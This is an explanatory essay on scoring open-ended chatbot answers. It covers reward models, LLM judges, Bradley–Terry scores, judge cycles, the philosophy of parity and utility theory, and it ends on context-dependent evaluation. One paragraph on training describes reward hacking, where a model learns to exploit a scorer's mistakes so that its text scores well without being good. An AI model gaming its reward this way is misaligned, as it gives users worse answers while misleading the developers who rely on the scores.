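# Single scores and the context-dependent quality of open-ended answers

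## How answers are scored and what the scores are used for

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce far more answers than people could grade, so developers leave much of the grading to other programs. One is the reward model, which learns from human or AI judgements to give an answer a numerical score. Developers use it mainly in training. Another is the judge, a language model prompted or trained to rate or compare answers. The results of this grading affect how a chatbot writes, which of several drafts its user sees, and which company's system tops a public ranking.

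A program can check some answers, for example by verifying a sum or running code against tests. Much of what people ask a chatbot for cannot be checked this way, and the score then represents somebody's opinion of what a good answer is.

### Open-ended requests

An open-ended request, such as "Write a poem about AI", has many acceptable answers, while a closed one, such as "What is the capital of France?", has a single correct answer. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) give two reasons why a request can have many answers in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*. Some requests leave out information the answerer needs. "Recommend me a good book", for example, doesn't mention the reader's age, interests or language. Other requests are precise but still allow many answers, such as the request for a poem or a request to prove that there are infinitely many primes, a theorem with at least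 200 known proofs.

Open-ended requests seem to make up more than half of what people ask. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted real messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and counted 26,070 open-ended requests and 8,817 closed ones. Kirsten and colleagues found that 75% of 500 questions from the same collection had more than one valid answer. These two figures are hardly independent, because both teams kept only short English messages and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites a separate estimate that open-ended generation makes up 56.4% of real use.

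The request "Explain what a p-value is" is a concept explanation, a type that makes up 23.6% of the open-ended requests in Jiang and colleagues' collection. A journalist who has to write up a drug trial in the next hour and a statistics student with an exam in the morning might both type it, word for word. There are two candidate answers.

*Answer A (short):* A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Suppose a drug trial gives p = 0.03. If the drug did nothing, a difference at least this big would turn up about 3 times in 100. This 3% is not the chance that the drug doesn't work.

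*Answer B (technical):* Let T be a test statistic whose large values count against the null hypothesis H₀, and let t be its observed value. The p-value is P(T ≥ t), computed under H₀. If H₀ is true and T is continuous, the p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a test that rejects H₀ whenever p ≤ α has a type I error rate of α.

Both answers are correct. The journalist can use A almost unchanged and can do very little with B, while the student who writes A in the exam will lose marks. The difference comes from the context, meaning the facts about the asker, the purpose and the situation that affect how good an answer is. The five-word request includes none of these facts.

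### How a reward model is made

Most reward models still follow a method that took its current form in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each request. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 requests in the dataset produced many more comparisons than that. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to guess what each customer had wanted. The researchers told them to skip a request if its purpose was very unclear, and acknowledged that on the others the guess might differ from what the customer had meant. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A contractor given the p-value request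 would have had to choose between A and B without knowing about the deadline or the exam.

Comparisons are not yet scores. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability that a rater will choose A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is one point ahead, 88% if A is two points ahead, and 95% if A is three points ahead.

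To learn scores from raters' choices, developers take a language model and give it a small final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. Given a request x and an answer y, the model outputs the score r(x, y). For each comparison in the data, a program computes the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. If the rater chose A and the model scores A one point above B, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the model instead scores B one point above A, the loss is 1.31. The program then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, on differences between scores.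 Training usually takes a single pass through the data because further passes tend to overfit, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that longer training brought no improvement in a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its predictions. Raters compare answers to the same request, so one could also add 10 to every score for the p-value request and subtract 5 from every score for a poem request without changing how well the scores fit the comparisons. An explanation that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 2. The zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by their own contractors averaged zero.

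Many collection forms record how strongly a rater prefers an answer, from "slightly better" to "much better", but Lambert notes that developers mostly keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Meta included the strength of the preference as an extra term in the loss for Llama 2, but dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

### How a judge produces a verdict

A judge does not need this training. In the simplest set-up, a developer gives a language model instructions, the request and the answer, then reads the verdict in the model's reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes prompts for the two main formats. For a rating, the judge is told to consider one answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and finish with a number from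 1 to 10. For a comparison, the judge is given two answers and the verdict is A, B or a tie. Other developers use other scales. The rating prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for example, calls for a whole number from 0 to 100 and no explanation. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) observes that researchers have rarely treated the choice of scale as an experimental variable. Many recent systems use a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, that the judge checks one at a time. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes how the results are then combined into one number.

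Comparing every pair among ten systems takes 45 comparisons per request, and among a hundred it takes 4,950. Rating each answer separately takes fewer judgments, but Zheng and colleagues warn that ratings can miss small differences between answers and may shift when a developer changes the judge model. Comparisons are sensitive to the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-4, the most consistent of the three 2023 judge models they tested, gave the same verdict on only 65% of pairs. They had made the pairs deliberately hard by taking both answers from the same model. Their remedy was to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won both times.

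The templates include the question and the answers, but not who is asking or why. They list depth and level of detail among the things to consider, which suits the student, but the journalist might want less of both. Such a score is context-free, meaning that it is a number r(x, y) that depends only on the request x and the answer y. Standard reward models also produce context-free scores. These scores can reflect the context only when the request describes it ("I'm a reporter and I have an hour"), since the context is then part of x.

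### Three uses for the number

**Reward in training.** In reinforcement learning, a program has the language model produce answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program draws a group of answers to one request, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. For example, rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 become about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the first answer becomes more likely and the last less likely. Subtracting the mean removes any constant shared by the scores, so GRPO can work with scores that are not comparable between requests. However, the scores must put answers to the same request in the right order and space them roughly correctly.

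Training also needs the answers to differ in score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) notes that a judge may give many satisfactory answers the same maximum score, which then no longer distinguishes them for training. One way to get finer scores is to compare each answer with a fixed reference answer. The reward model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) does this for open-ended tasks, and the reward is the estimated probability that the new answer is better than the reference.

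Unlike the other uses of scores, training changes the language model to make it score higher. Over thousands of updates, the model can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes and produce text that scores well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* states that shortcuts are easy to find in open-ended tasks. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against it with a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

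**Choosing the best of several answers.** In best-of-n selection, a system generates n answers to one request, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. The scores only have to rank the right answer first, so the gaps between them and the order of the other answers don't matter. If a reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 1.9, the journalist and the student both receive B.

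**Ranking systems on a leaderboard.** Chatbot Arena, which researchers opened in 2023, lets visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer before seeing the models' names. It drew around 30,000 votes in its first month. The Bradley–Terry formula can turn such votes into a ranking of whole systems rather than single answers. Unlike in OpenAI's contractor study, the voters ask the questions themselves and know why they are asking, but the published ranking doesn't include those reasons. Lambert reports in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that Arena, as the company is now called, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026 from testing models for businesses.

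*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes an automatic version that replaces the voters with GPT-4, which compares each system's answer to 500 hard requests from the Arena with that of a baseline model. Either way, the ranking places more demands on the scores than training or selection does, because it combines verdicts on very different requests. If the verdicts are ratings, a 7 for a poem has to mean the same as a 7 for an explanation of p-values. If they are wins and losses, somebody has to decide how much each request should count. Raw reward-model scores are a poor basis for such a ranking because nothing in their training ties one request's scores to another's. *CE-RM* (2026) also cites evidence that Bradley–Terry reward models are weakly calibrated and transfer poorly between requests.

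### Why reward models and judges belong together

Reward models and evaluation metrics both take in generated text and output a score for its quality, but they come from research communities that seldom read each other. A citation analysis in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) found that fewer than 10% of the papers cited in either literature came from the other. Gehrmann sees scope as the main difference between the two, since evaluation metrics tend to measure one specific quality, whereas a reward model has to handle every task that comes up in training.

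In practice, the roles of judges and reward models overlap. Developers use judges to produce the comparisons used to train reward models, and also as a direct source of reward, which is why Lambert treats them as "generative reward models". *JudgeBench* (2024) tests both on the same pairs of answers. A judge compares the two answers, while a reward model scores each alone and the higher score counts as its choice. Lambert describes judges as generally behind ordinary reward models on such tests, but Jia and colleagues have since beaten strong open reward models on four benchmarks with a judge that had no special training. For the p-value request, the choice between them makes little difference because both receive the same five words and the same two answers.

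### Three claims about single scores

Objections to scoring open-ended answers with one number tend to run three claims together.

One problem is that the context is missing. A context-free score ranks A and B the same way whoever is asking, so the ranking is wrong for either the journalist or the student. If this were the only problem, a context-conditioned score r(x, c, y), where c describes the asker's situation, would fix it.

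A different claim is that the score merges different people's judgements. Ten editors in the journalist's place, all told about the deadline, may still split six to four over whether A is the better answer to print from. A reward model that learns from all ten gives a single number, which need not match any one editor's view. More detail about the deadline would not resolve the disagreement, but recording each editor's judgements separately might help.

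The most far-reaching claim is that quality has no single scale. Even a single editor with a fixed deadline may find A easier to read and B more exact, and see no correct way to weigh readability against exactness. Neither answer would then be better, but they would not be equally good either. Describing the deadline more fully or scoring answers separately for this editor would not help, because no single number would correctly represent how good each answer is.

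Suppose that raters divide evenly between A and B. Half of them may have pictured a journalist and half a student. They may all have pictured the same reader but have different tastes, or each may have found the choice impossible and picked at random. The reward model receives the same labels in all three cases.

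## When one number can represent how good an answer is

A score represents a ranking of answers if better answers always get higher numbers and equally good answers get the same number. In symbols, where y ≿ z means "y is at least as good as z", a score u represents the ranking if y ≿ z exactly when u(y) ≥ u(z) for every pair of answers y and z. This definition concerns only whether such numbers exist, not whether a developer could learn them from data.

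### Complete and transitive rankings

For a finite set of answers, suitable numbers exist exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Complete means that of any two answers, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitive means that if y ≿ z and z ≿ w, then y ≿ w. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls both properties reasonable assumptions about preferences, though philosophers and AI researchers have challenged each one. Infinite sets need further conditions, but the finite case is enough here because a chatbot builds its answers from a fixed vocabulary and stops at a maximum length.

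One half of the proof is immediate. Any ranking that a score represents has both properties because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive.

For the other half, we score each answer by counting the answers, itself included, that it is at least as good as. Suppose y ≿ z. By transitivity, y is at least as good as everything that z is at least as good as, so y's score is no lower than z's. If y is strictly better than z, y's count also includes y itself, which z's count does not, so y's score is higher. For example, if an editor thinks one of four explanations of p-values is the best, two are equally good and one is the worst, the scores are 4, 3, 3 and 1.

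These numbers carry the order and nothing else. The scores 100, 2, 2 and −7 would represent the same ranking just as well.

### One request, two askers

For the p-value request, the short answer A is better for the journalist and the technical answer B is better for the student. A context-free score r(x, y) cannot represent both rankings, because the journalist's ranking requires r(x, A) > r(x, B) and the student's requires r(x, B) > r(x, A).

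The proof holds wherever the score comes from, so a larger reward model, a better prompt for the judge or more training data would not help. One preference reversal, a pair of answers whose order changes with the context, rules out every context-free score.

A context-conditioned score r(x, c, y) can represent this reversal. A scores 1 and B scores 0 when c is the journalist's situation, and they swap scores when c is the student's. With more answers and contexts, one can apply the counting recipe separately in each context, provided that each context has a complete and transitive ranking. The reversal is therefore a problem only for scores that don't take the context as an input.

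A defender of context-free scores can argue that a chatbot often receives only the five words and has to send something, so the ranking that matters is which answers are better to send when nobody knows who is asking. If that ranking is complete and transitive, as it may well be, a context-free score represents it. But it differs from the journalist's ranking and from the student's, and its top answer will be the wrong one for some of the people who ask.

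Even when the context is specified, the two properties may not hold. One editor with one deadline might prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or might be unable to compare some answers.

### Cycles

A third answer to the p-value request, C, works through every step of a calculation from a real drug trial. The editor rates the three answers from 1 to 3 on three criteria.

| Answer | Readability | Exactness | Worked example |
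|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B (technical) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C (full calculation) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the editor counts one answer as better than another if it wins on most of the criteria. A beats B on readability and on the worked example. B beats C on readability and exactness. C beats A on exactness and on the worked example. A score that matched these judgments would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The editor also has no best answer to print, because each of the three loses to another.

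The cycle arises because the rule counts wins and ignores their margins. If the editor adds up the ratings instead, each answer gets 6 and all three tie. If readability counts double, A gets 9, B gets 8 and C gets 7. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that reward models with several attributes still make their final decisions by such weighted sums, and so remain transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same cycle in the 1780s, with voters in place of criteria.

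**Bradley–Terry scores and cyclic preferences.** Suppose raters always choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) add up to zero whatever the scores are, so they cannot all be positive. The average loss is lowest when all three gaps are zero, and the Bradley–Terry formula then predicts 50% for every pair, even though the raters' choices are perfectly predictable.

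Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* by giving each answer a vector instead of a single number. In the simplest version, the vector has two coordinates, and the preference score of an answer at (p₁, q₁) over one at (p₂, q₂) is p₁q₂ − q₁p₂. This score replaces the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. If A is at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87), the three are evenly spaced around a circle, and the preference scores of A over B, B over C and C over A are all 0.87. Each answer then beats the next with a probability of about 70%, and doubling the length of the vectors raises this to 97%.

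If every answer has the same second coordinate, say 1, the preference score becomes p₁ − p₂, which is the Bradley–Terry model again. So an ordinary reward model puts all answers on a straight line. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with enough pairs of coordinates can reproduce any pattern of pairwise preference scores. Their model also needs only one pass per answer, whereas a model that reads two answers at a time needs one for every pair.

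Zhang and colleagues' model predicted choices almost perfectly on data they built to be cyclic, while the Bradley–Terry model did no better than random guessing. Their model also beat Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But that test pairs a good answer with a worse one, so the gain is not evidence that real preferences contain cycles.

Even when a model can represent a cycle, developers still have to decide which answer to send. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if no answer beats all the others, the preferences must contain a cycle. A cycle can also exist when one answer does beat all the others, because three of the remaining answers may form a cycle among themselves. Such a cycle doesn't matter in best-of-n selection, which only has to find the top answer. If there is no top answer, developers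 can treat the choice as a game between two players and train the language model towards a mixture of answers that no rival beats more than half the time. If A, B and C form a cycle with equal margins, this means sending each a third of the time.

### How often judges' choices are cyclic

Most of the recent measurements concern automated judges. A useful baseline is a judge that picks at random. It would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because three comparisons have eight possible outcomes and two of them are circular.

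Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks systems by comparing their answers with those of one fixed baseline. They took three systems' answers to each instruction and had a judge compare every pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on the systems, and the rate was highest when the three were about equally strong. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, not far from the rate random choices would produce, and the order of the answers affected its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. Order effects don't fully explain the intransitivity, because GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were still intransitive on some instructions where swapping the answers changed none of its verdicts.

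When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, no three of the 20 systems still formed a cycle. The win rates still did not fit one scale exactly. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry score predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. It actually won 72%. Such small misfits made the ranking depend on the baseline, and only 20% of the systems kept the same rank with every baseline.

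Not all newer judges have done better. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested judges on long answers to factual questions and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic on average, but across the four criteria, between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so a single cycle is less than 2% of a document's triples. Reversing verdicts to remove the cycles did not reliably bring the rankings closer to human ones, so Gupta and Kumar treated the cycles as scattered noise.

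In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found no strict cycles when six judges, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, compared school texts for ease of understanding and student essays for quality. This is partly because they counted a pair as tied whenever swapping the order changed the verdict, so a cycle could appear only if the verdicts on all three pairs in a triple stayed the same in both orders. They did find that in 3.6% to 29.3% of triples, depending on the judge and the texts, the first text tied with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third did not tie. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had already traced most intransitive verdicts to ties. They broke the ties by adding up the probabilities that the judge model gave to a win, a tie and a loss in the two orders. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, this and a related method cut the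 share of small groups of answers with intransitive verdicts from 15.22% to as little as 4.40%.

Intransitive ties threaten single scores much less than cycles do. Suppose that three essays have true qualities of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and that a judge notices only differences greater than 1. The first essay will tie with the second, and the second with the third, but the third will beat the first. One number per essay, together with the judge's threshold, explains every verdict. Brocai and Becker similarly argue that inconsistent verdicts on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. Across their judges and texts, consistency on pairs that people had rated far apart correlated strongly with agreement with the human ranking (a rank correlation of 0.90), while consistency on close pairs correlated only weakly with it (0.25).

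A judge can also produce cycles by changing its criteria from one pair to the next, for example by comparing A with B on readability and B with C on exactness. Each criterion may be transitive on its own, with the cycle coming from the switch between them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, call this situational preference. To test for it, they had a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers. Disagreement between the two orders of a pair fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to give a proper ranking fell by 11.0%. These modest reductions suggest that shifting criteria explain only some of the inconsistency. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) describes a similar problem in document search, where judgements become intransitive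 when a document can be relevant to a query in several valid ways.

Feng and colleagues also gave their tests to 20 graduate-level annotators. When six answers to a question were close in quality, an average of 6.5 of the annotators' 30 verdicts would have had to change to make them consistent, compared with 4.1 for the best AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But different people judged the two orders of each pair, so the human figure includes disagreement between people as well as inconsistency within each person's judgements.

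The absence of cycles is no proof of a good ranking either. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count cycles with a formula from classical statistics. If n options each meet once and option i wins sᵢ times, the number of circular triples is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

When three options form a cycle, each wins once and T = 1. When they can be ranked consistently, they win 2, 1 and 0 times, and T = 0. Pokharel and colleagues note that a judge could choose a random ranking for each run, base its verdicts on it, and never produce a cycle. They therefore also measure whether rankings stay the same from run to run. Among three language models prioritising homeless households and emergency patients, Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen gave the most stable rankings.

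The measurements give little reason to think that answer quality is itself circular. Most violations occur between answers of nearly equal quality, and many depend on the order of presentation or on ties.

### Answers that resist comparison

Completeness is harder to test, because most rating forms make the rater choose. The main argument against completeness is the small-improvement argument, one of two that the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) relies on in *The possibility of parity*. Chang's example is a choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving, but the p-value answers work equally well.

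Even when the editor and the deadline stay the same, the editor may find answer A easier to read and answer B more exact, and judge neither to be better overall. Replacing one clumsy word in A produces a better answer, A+. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also have to be better than B. But the editor still judges neither A+ nor B to be better, because one better word does not settle how much exactness is worth giving up for readability. So A and B were not equally good.

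No score can reproduce these judgements. Neither A nor B is better, so they would need the same score, and the same is true of A+ and B. A and A+ would then have the same score, although A+ is better.

The argument targets the trichotomy thesis, that of any two comparable items, either one is better or they are equally good. Chang concludes that A and B are "on a par", a fourth way two things can compare, though one can instead conclude that they are incomparable. *Parity and Comparability* divides the case for parity into three parts: none of the three usual relations (better, worse, equally good) holds, the items are nevertheless comparable, and vagueness is not the explanation.

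The second part depends on the chaining argument. It starts with a version of A so garbled that it is plainly worse than B, and therefore comparable with B. A series of tiny improvements in readability then turns this version into A. If a tiny change in one respect can never make a comparable pair incomparable, every version in the chain is comparable with B, including A. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument has the form of the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing them all does. If "comparable" is vague in the way "heap" is, the tiny steps don't prove that A is comparable with B.

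The dispute between parity and incomparability makes no difference to a score, because either one leaves a gap in the ranking, but it does matter to the person choosing. Chang thinks that a choice between items on a par can be rationally justified, whereas a choice between incomparable items cannot. In *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, Carlson gives a condition for parity using only the relation "better than", and shows that under some plausible assumptions exactly the pairs on a par meet it.

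One reply to the small-improvement argument is that A and B do stand in one of the three usual relations, but the editor does not know which. On this view the true ranking is complete, so a score exists even if nobody can label the pair with confidence. Chang's *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* rejects ignorance as the explanation of such cases. The reply is strong when quality depends on a fact that someone could find out. If the better answer is the one that leaves fewer readers with a false belief about p-values, the editor could test both on readers and compare the counts. The reply is weaker when the editor knows all such facts and is unsure only how to weigh readability against exactness, since it is hard to say what further discovery would settle that.

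Another reply, which the philosopher John Broome has defended, is that "better" is vague and has borderline cases, just as "bald" does. It is then indeterminate whether A is better than B, and each way of making the word precise would give a complete ranking. Chang answers that stipulation can settle a borderline case but not a hard comparison. Once people stipulate that a man with 500 hairs counts as bald, they have nothing left to resolve, whereas an editor who stipulates that A counts as better can still ask how the two answers really compare. Critics respond that this assumes there is a further fact about how A and B compare, which is the point in dispute.

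A forced choice shows only what someone picked, and the scores that a reward model learns for A and B don't show that the comparison was hard. This weakens the more practical argument for a complete ranking, which is that the editor has to print something and the chatbot has to send something.

Choices across several pairs can reveal when single scores don't fit. Suppose raters choose A over B half the time, but choose A+, a version of A with one better word, over A 95% of the time because the improvement stands out side by side. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A and B equal scores and A+ a score about three points higher, so it predicts that A+ will also beat B 95% of the time. If the small-improvement argument describes the case correctly, A+ will beat B only about half the time, and no set of scores will fit all three comparisons.

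The judgements about A, B and A+ form the pattern of two ties and one clear win that Brocai and Becker found so often. Insensitivity to small differences would explain this pattern equally well, but a fourth answer can separate the two explanations. This answer, A++, improves on A+ by enough for the judge to notice. If all the answers lie on one scale and the judge misses only differences below some fixed size, A++ must be more than twice that size above A, so B cannot tie with both A and A++. If B does tie with A, A+ and A++, one scale with one threshold cannot explain the judgements. Brocai and Becker analysed only triples, which are too small for this test.

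### Several scores in place of one

Numbers can still represent a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked, as long as each option gets more than one score. In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a utility theory that doesn't assume every pair of options can be compared. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over gambles. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) cites both works.

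If one function measures readability and another measures exactness, A might score 3 and 1, A+ 3.1 and 1, and B 2 and 3. A+ is better than A because it is more readable and equally exact. Neither A nor A+ ranks above or below B, because both are more readable than B but less exact. This reproduces the small-improvement case. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets the functions as the different tastes one person might turn out to have, and the ranking as whatever those tastes agree on. Someone who thinks "better" is vague could use the same mathematics, with one function for each way of making the word precise.

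The drawback is that the set often doesn't determine which answer is better. Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each answer, so somebody has to weigh the functions against each other, which the editor could not justify doing. The attribute vectors that some reward models produce have the same problem.

### Size as well as order

Training depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, and so does choosing an answer when the chatbot does not know who is asking. Suppose that half the people who send the p-value request are journalists, who rank answer A first, a compromise answer M second and answer B third, and that the other half are students, who rank them in the opposite order. If each person's best answer is worth 1 and their worst is worth 0, A and B each have an average value of 0.5. M is then the best answer to send if it is worth 0.7 to both groups and the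 worst if it is worth 0.3, even though the rankings are the same in both cases.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave such numbers a meaning in the 1940s by asking people to rank gambles, or "lotteries", as well as sure outcomes. If a journalist is indifferent between M for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B, then M is worth 0.7 to her. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) sets out the four conditions that the ranking of lotteries must meet:

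- *Completeness:* of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity:* if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- *Continuity:* if L ≿ M ≿ N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence:* mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is better.

The four conditions hold exactly when some utility function's expected value ranks all the lotteries correctly. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) explains that this function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so the only changes that preserve the ranking are multiplying all the values by a positive number and adding a constant. Setting the best answer at 1 and the worst at 0 for both groups was therefore a convention. Averaging the journalist's values with the student's also requires assuming that moving from worst to best matters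 equally to each, and their rankings of lotteries don't show whether it does.

An editor violates continuity if they would accept no extra risk of a factual error, however small, for any gain in readability. For this editor, no gamble between a superbly readable answer and a false one is as good as a dull but correct answer. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies continuity as the condition that makes a single number sufficient, and develops a lexicographic alternative, which compares options on the most important value first and uses the next only to break ties.

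The theorem matters for reinforcement learning, where people commonly assume that any goal can be expressed as maximising an expected sum of rewards. This assumption is called the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that the four conditions are necessary and sufficient for ranking outcomes by the expectation of a single number, and that a further condition is needed if the reward has to come step by step from the agent's immediate experience. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from this that a reward function can encode only goals under which any two options can be compared.

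Lambert goes further and says that essentially none of the conditions hold when developers train on human preferences, because these drift over time, depend on context and framing, can be intransitive, and have many dimensions that are reduced to one number. Intransitive preferences violate a condition, but dependence on context doesn't if the context is an input to the score. A weighted sum of ten attributes can also satisfy all four conditions, so having many dimensions is a problem only when there is no correct set of weights.

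### What Bradley–Terry scores leave open

Developers train scores on choices between two answers to the same request, not on lotteries. These choices leave one arbitrary constant free for each request, because adding the same number to the scores of all its answers would fit the choices equally well.

| Kind of score | Changes that make no difference | What has a meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Score that represents a ranking | Any change that keeps the order | Which answer is better |
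| Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Order, and how large one gap is relative to another |
| Bradley–Terry score | Adding a separate constant for each request | Order and gaps among answers to one request |

If two systems answer the same 500 requests, the constants cancel in the difference between their average scores, so they don't affect the comparison. But they can distort the results of applying one cutoff to answers to different requests. A developer who keeps every training answer that scores above 2 may end up with many mediocre poems and few good explanations because the poem requests happened to get higher constants.

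Even within one request, a gap measures how reliably raters choose one answer over the other, which may not match how much better that answer is. If 99% of raters prefer the version of A without a spelling mistake, the gap is 4.6 points. If raters split 60 to 40 between A and B as the better explanation, the gap is 0.4, although that choice matters much more to the journalist and the student than a spelling mistake does. Reading Bradley–Terry gaps as utilities requires also assuming that choices become more reliable as the stakes increase.

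Comparisons between answers to different requests could tie the constants together. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not restrict raters to comparing answers to the same request. It mixes requests for a different purpose, to make raters' labels more reliable, since two answers to different requests tend to differ more in quality. If enough such comparisons linked all the requests, only one constant would remain for the whole dataset. But a rater would have to say whether a moving poem about AI is better than a clear explanation of p-values, and the labels would fix a common scale only if that question has an answer. Completeness is a much stronger assumption across requests than within one, because the answers serve different purposes.

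## How an answer's value depends on who asks and why

The journalist and the student need different explanations of p-values because they will use the explanations for different purposes. Purpose is only one kind of context, and a chatbot can learn some kinds far more easily than others.

### Kinds of context

The asker's purpose and prior knowledge are the easiest to learn, since the asker can state both in a few words. A beginner and an engineer who ask what distillation means in machine learning need different answers, and either could say which they are. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sort the facts that requests often leave out into two groups. One describes the user, including expertise, age, location, profession and cultural background. The other describes the answer the user wants, such as length, format, angle and intended audience.

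Place and culture can be partly guessed. A tenant who asks how much notice to give a landlord needs an answer based on one country's law. The language of the request and the phone's location, if the app shares it, narrow the options, but someone in Paris may be asking about a flat in Montreal.

A user's needs and vulnerabilities are harder to account for. Malaviya and colleagues describe a user who asks whether coffee is good for you. An answer about antioxidants and alertness suits most people but not those with certain health conditions. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) points to health, finance and emergencies as areas where an answer that looks reasonable can be unsafe if facts about the user are missing. The user may not want to mention a condition, or may not know about it. What people say they want can also be a poor guide to what they need. In *The Collapse of the Fact Value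 Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Putnam (2004) quotes the economist Amartya Sen's remark that people in long-standing deprivation often cut their desires down to "realistic" proportions. Such a person might be satisfied with an answer that leaves out help they could have had.

An answer's rating also depends on context that comes from the rating process rather than the asker, such as the criterion the rater has to apply. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, worked with clinical researchers on tests of how chatbots handle mental health crises. In one scenario, a woman with racing thoughts and grandiose plans, who has not slept for two nights, asks which city would be best for a new venture. CIP's *When Safety Evals Select Against the Best Responses* warns that such tests, though meant to reduce harm, may reject the answers a skilled practitioner would give. The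 same answer could therefore fail under one instruction and pass under another. Developers know what they told their raters, but a reward model trained on the resulting labels usually doesn't receive those instructions.

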